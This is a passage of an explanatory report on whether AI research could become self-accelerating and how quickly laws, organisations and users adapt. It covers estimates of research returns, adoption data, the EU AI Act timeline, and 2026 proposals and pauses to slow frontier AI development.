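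| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest figure, the 9% estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort, but not efficiency, has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

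Another way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ does not rely on surveys. One extra index point seems to be worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30%, the loop would reach the threshold only if that share exceeded half, and at 15% no share would be high enough. But the 15% to 30% range comes from older studies of different tasks, and AI companies do not publish the spending share.

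The evidence therefore suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but is too weak to show this conclusively. Money can also strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in revenue that a company can spend on computers and data to improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower, so they leave them out of their main calculation. Together, the research and economic loops could produce acceleration even if neither would alone.

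### Narrow and broad capability

The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Narrow capability could accelerate while its effect on broad capability weakened.

Narrow acceleration might also be brief. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's potential, optimisation can at most double its efficiency. Agents good at this kind of work might produce a spurt of progress and then run out of things to optimise, unless they also learn to improve the parts of AI development that are harder to test. A spurt could still have lasting effects if it included a discovery with wider use, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

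So far, AI has had a much smaller effect on the economy than on programming. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Because new technology takes time to spread through an economy, the survey is weak evidence about what AI systems can do, but stronger evidence that fast progress inside AI companies need not produce equally fast progress elsewhere.

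### Is AI progress speeding up?

METR's time horizon gives no clear sign of acceleration. Anthropic's figures for its own models show a 22-fold increase in the year from March 2024 and an 8-fold increase the next year. With METR's lower figure for the second of the three models, the increases are 15-fold and 12-fold. Growth was very fast in both years, but no faster in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate may still have very different effects once it reaches days or weeks.

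METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled within a year suggests that each round of research does speed up the next. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, which works only when progress is steady. If METR's estimate is right and progress is speeding up, this method underestimates the return, so the true threshold would be below 15%. But part of the doubling may have come from more staff and computers, so the speedup is not necessarily self-sustaining.

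TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental judgement, provides mixed evidence, because the models' efficiency has begun to rise faster but their final results have not. We would roughly expect this if AI were speeding up a narrow part of research more than research as a whole.

Burtsev warns that the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI improvement has become self-amplifying. A company that doubles its computing power may improve its models faster even if each advance contributes little to the next. AI improvement could also become self-amplifying some time before anyone noticed, because the extra growth would be small at first. He therefore recommends measuring the feedback itself over several generations of models.

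He also shows that AI companies could have a self-amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose each advance at one of two companies leads to later advances worth 0.6 times as much at that company and 0.5 times as much at the other, which copies or builds on it. Within either company alone, each round of improvements would be smaller than the last, but across both, each round would be 1.1 times the size of the last. These figures are invented, but published research, shared software and staff who change employers all carry ideas between real companies. An estimate that covers only Anthropic, or only OpenAI, could therefore miss much of the loop.

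In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but his company also has a commercial interest in being seen as close to such a system. Even if he is right, automating the research would not guarantee that it speeds up, because each improvement could still be harder to find than the last.

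Independent forecasters were more cautious in a survey that METR published in August 2025. The typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. Both groups answered before coding agents took over most of the programming at companies such as Anthropic, so their views may have changed since.

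Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run a randomised trial of how much extra capability helps researchers, which could replace much of this guesswork. A company could give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing power for experiments, and compare what they achieved after a few months. If the models were one index point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 15%, which would take many teams or a long time. With models five points apart, the difference at the threshold should be roughly a factor of two, which a much smaller trial could detect.

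## How fast laws, organisations and users adapt

However fast AI research becomes, a hospital that buys new diagnostic software still has to test it on its own patients' records, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Diffusion, the spread of a new method or technology into ordinary use, consists of steps like these. Few people dispute that many of them are slow, but opinions differ on whether this slowness protects society from fast AI research or leaves it exposed.

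### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This period would start soon after AI systems can together match the effort of all human researchers, which they expect within twenty years and perhaps much sooner.

To estimate how much research this would take, they use Jones's equation with $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4. Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives technological growth of $0.75/2.4 \times 4\%$, or 1.25% a year. For progress to run ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year. After a decade, it is about 620 times its original level:

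$$10^{1/0.75} \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

They think AI would supply far more than this. When they wrote, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

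The margin shrinks if most of the remaining research has to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try an equation in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort. Under that equation, multiplying effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even without the fishing-out effect, and they accept that the case is no longer clear.

They add that slow fields need not hold back the average pace of progress, since mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as they do now.

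### When people do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such a decade might be like by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. In the real crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, but they settled on a naval blockade after days of argument. Kennedy's brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

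The danger of faster progress comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which people fall behind technology. If everything sped up equally, the same events would only happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare asymmetric acceleration to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect example, because Soviet ships needed days to reach the island and both governments used that time to think. Faster research would not immediately make ships faster. An attack entirely inside computer networks would give people much less time to think.

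### Why slow adoption might act as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. O'Reilly illustrates the last stage with factory electrification, which brought little advantage at first. Owners had built their factories around one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer*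 (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half roughly two decades later.

Safety also slows adoption. Prospect cites hospital software for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because roads produce many unusual situations. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan adds that the consequences of errors matter. A person can correct a flawed research summary, but an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the money. He expects agents to learn much of this work inside real organisations, at the pace those organisations allow.

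Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improving AI would remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI system. For example, a hospital would still have to permit a better model to treat patients. But they concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

People can have access to an AI tool without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI should be compared with smartphones, search and social media, which spread in years, and not with the personal computer. It also points out that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one.

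### What the two sides disagree about

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow to adapt. This slowness delays the harm if AI can do serious damage or concentrate power only after wide adoption, but it is a weakness if a few people can use AI to do either before most organisations have adopted it.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told Narayanan that she worries companies will use AI mainly to build better AI, so that outsiders see few effects until very capable systems appear within a few years. Narayanan answered that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual, whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra also objected that adoption is complete only when the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts AI, while the first dangerous use could come from someone who ignores the rules.

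In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about diffusion therefore covers jobs and the economy but not misuse. For misuse, they rely on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do, and on better protection throughout society.

Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. It would also count against his view if training in games and simulations transferred well to messy real work. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development is some evidence of the first kind, but people still supervise that work, and the estimate covers the field where AI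 is strongest.

### Evidence on adoption

Technologies used to spread very slowly between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag shortened throughout the period, starting long before computers.

AI chatbots reached many countries almost at once because people needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection. But early access does not guarantee heavy use. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had begun to adopt new technologies sooner than they once did, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used them had widened.

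The difference between access and use also appears within rich countries. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function in 2025, though few used agents in any given function. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, put the share of American working hours spent using generative AI at 0.5% to 3.5%, although 40% of adults used it. The National gives a later estimate of 5.7% for August 2025. If the estimates are comparable, use was growing quickly from a low level.

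The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives much lower figures than 88%, probably because it includes many small firms and asks only about recent use. An early question asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share of firms doing so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The Bureau later asked about use in any business function, and that share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At half a percentage point a month, AI use would take almost five more years to reach half of firms, though adoption often speeds up in the middle.

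Even among programmers, who adopted AI early, output has risen less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

Amdahl's law may explain why releases speed up less than coding does. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and coding is 36% of the work behind a release, the whole release goes only 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. Downloads have not risen, which suggests that users' limited time to try new software is a further constraint.

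### One law and the models it had to cover

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by how risky its use is. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. The next table shows the Act's progress alongside some of the leading models of the time.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, released in 2020 |
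| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | ChatGPT, released a week earlier |
| June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4, released in March |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, released the same month |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties | Claude Opus 5, released the same month |
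| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as recruitment | not yet known |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products | not yet known |

The original proposal for the EU AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the member states were able to respond to this unexpected development by adding such duties during the negotiations. But the duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and developers had released several generations of models by then.

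The EU AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. Under the new dates, given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the main duties will apply to recruitment software more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

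The amendment took about eight months. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. EU lawmakers can evidently act within a year when they agree on a narrow change, but preparing thousands of companies and regulators to follow a broad law takes much longer.

### When institutions moved fast

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. Researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and the mRNA technique. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could afford to build up production during the trials. Regulators examined results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

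The size of the trial also saved time, a shortcut the streptomycin trial did not have. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 43,000 people took part and 170 fell ill with Covid in the main comparison, 162 of them in the placebo group. In such a trial, researchers wait for enough people to catch the disease, so with half as many participants they would have waited roughly twice as long.

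The Montreal Protocol was a fast international agreement. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 and agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. But Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about these chemicals in 1974, so governments had more than a decade of research to draw on.

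A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a government could not easily gain by refusing to join. Members could tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without asking every country to ratify a new agreement, which shortened the time between improvements to the rules.

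Like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, frontier AI comes from a small number of companies, which should make an agreement easier. But AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, and experts disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about ozone depletion by the late 1980s. Making laws flexible is easier than reproducing those conditions. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the training-computation threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models without a new law.

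### Using AI to deliberate faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before a crisis, and to remove rules that would stop governments from using them.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain. The model read the members' opinions on political questions, drafted statements they might all support, and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. This is good evidence that AI can help draft a compromise, but weaker evidence about real legislation, because the participants had nothing to win or lose from the result.

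Faster drafting would not by itself shorten the time companies get to prepare for a new law. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and lawmakers originally planned a further 24 months before most duties for high-risk AI systems began. If AI had halved the first period, those duties would have been due to begin after about 44 months instead of 63.

### Slowing AI development

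People have proposed slowing AI for several years. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading company agreed. The same year Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a narrower scheme. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify its rivals, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. The Future of Life Institute later called for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the call.

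According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

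Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies want outside help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. Penalties for continuing can change that choice. If each company would instead prefer to slow down whenever its rivals did, inspections that let them trust one another might be enough without penalties.

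Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes the same rivalry between countries. Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones, so American companies fear that a pause would end their lead.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strong restrictions on AI development. They argue that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and other countries can match the leading models within months. They also argue that restrictions burden companies and ordinary users who have done nothing wrong, and they prefer many separate defences across society. Against biological attacks, for example, Narayanan would rather control the materials an attacker has to buy. However, he told Cotra that sufficiently strong evidence could justify some form of pause.

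This is a serious objection to a permanent ban. It is a weaker objection to a short delay, since a few months could give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models. But slowing down would also postpone any medicines that better AI might help to find.

The National argues that businesses would lose little from a slowdown because most do not yet make full use of the AI they have. That may be true of most firms, but less so of scientists and programmers, who often benefit from a better model straight away.

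### Where matters stood in December 2026

Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety, and that the company says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has since released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover part of the lost time.

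Amodei also wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, compulsory testing, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. According to UA.News' *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026), he compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and proposes a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Such a limit would address the prisoner's dilemma directly, but regulators would first need a reliable way to measure how fast AI is improving itself.

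OpenAI suggested one possible measure, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it covers only the pretrained model. Later training and better tools can make a system much more capable without lowering perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress that AI agents now make.

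OpenAI also proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the cap rising as safety methods improved. At the start of December, this cap and Amodei's legal limit were both still proposals. Anthropic's delay is long enough for a security team to repair thousands of faults, but very short for a legislature. Even if Anthropic waits until January to start training, it will start about 11 months before the EU's first high-risk duties apply.
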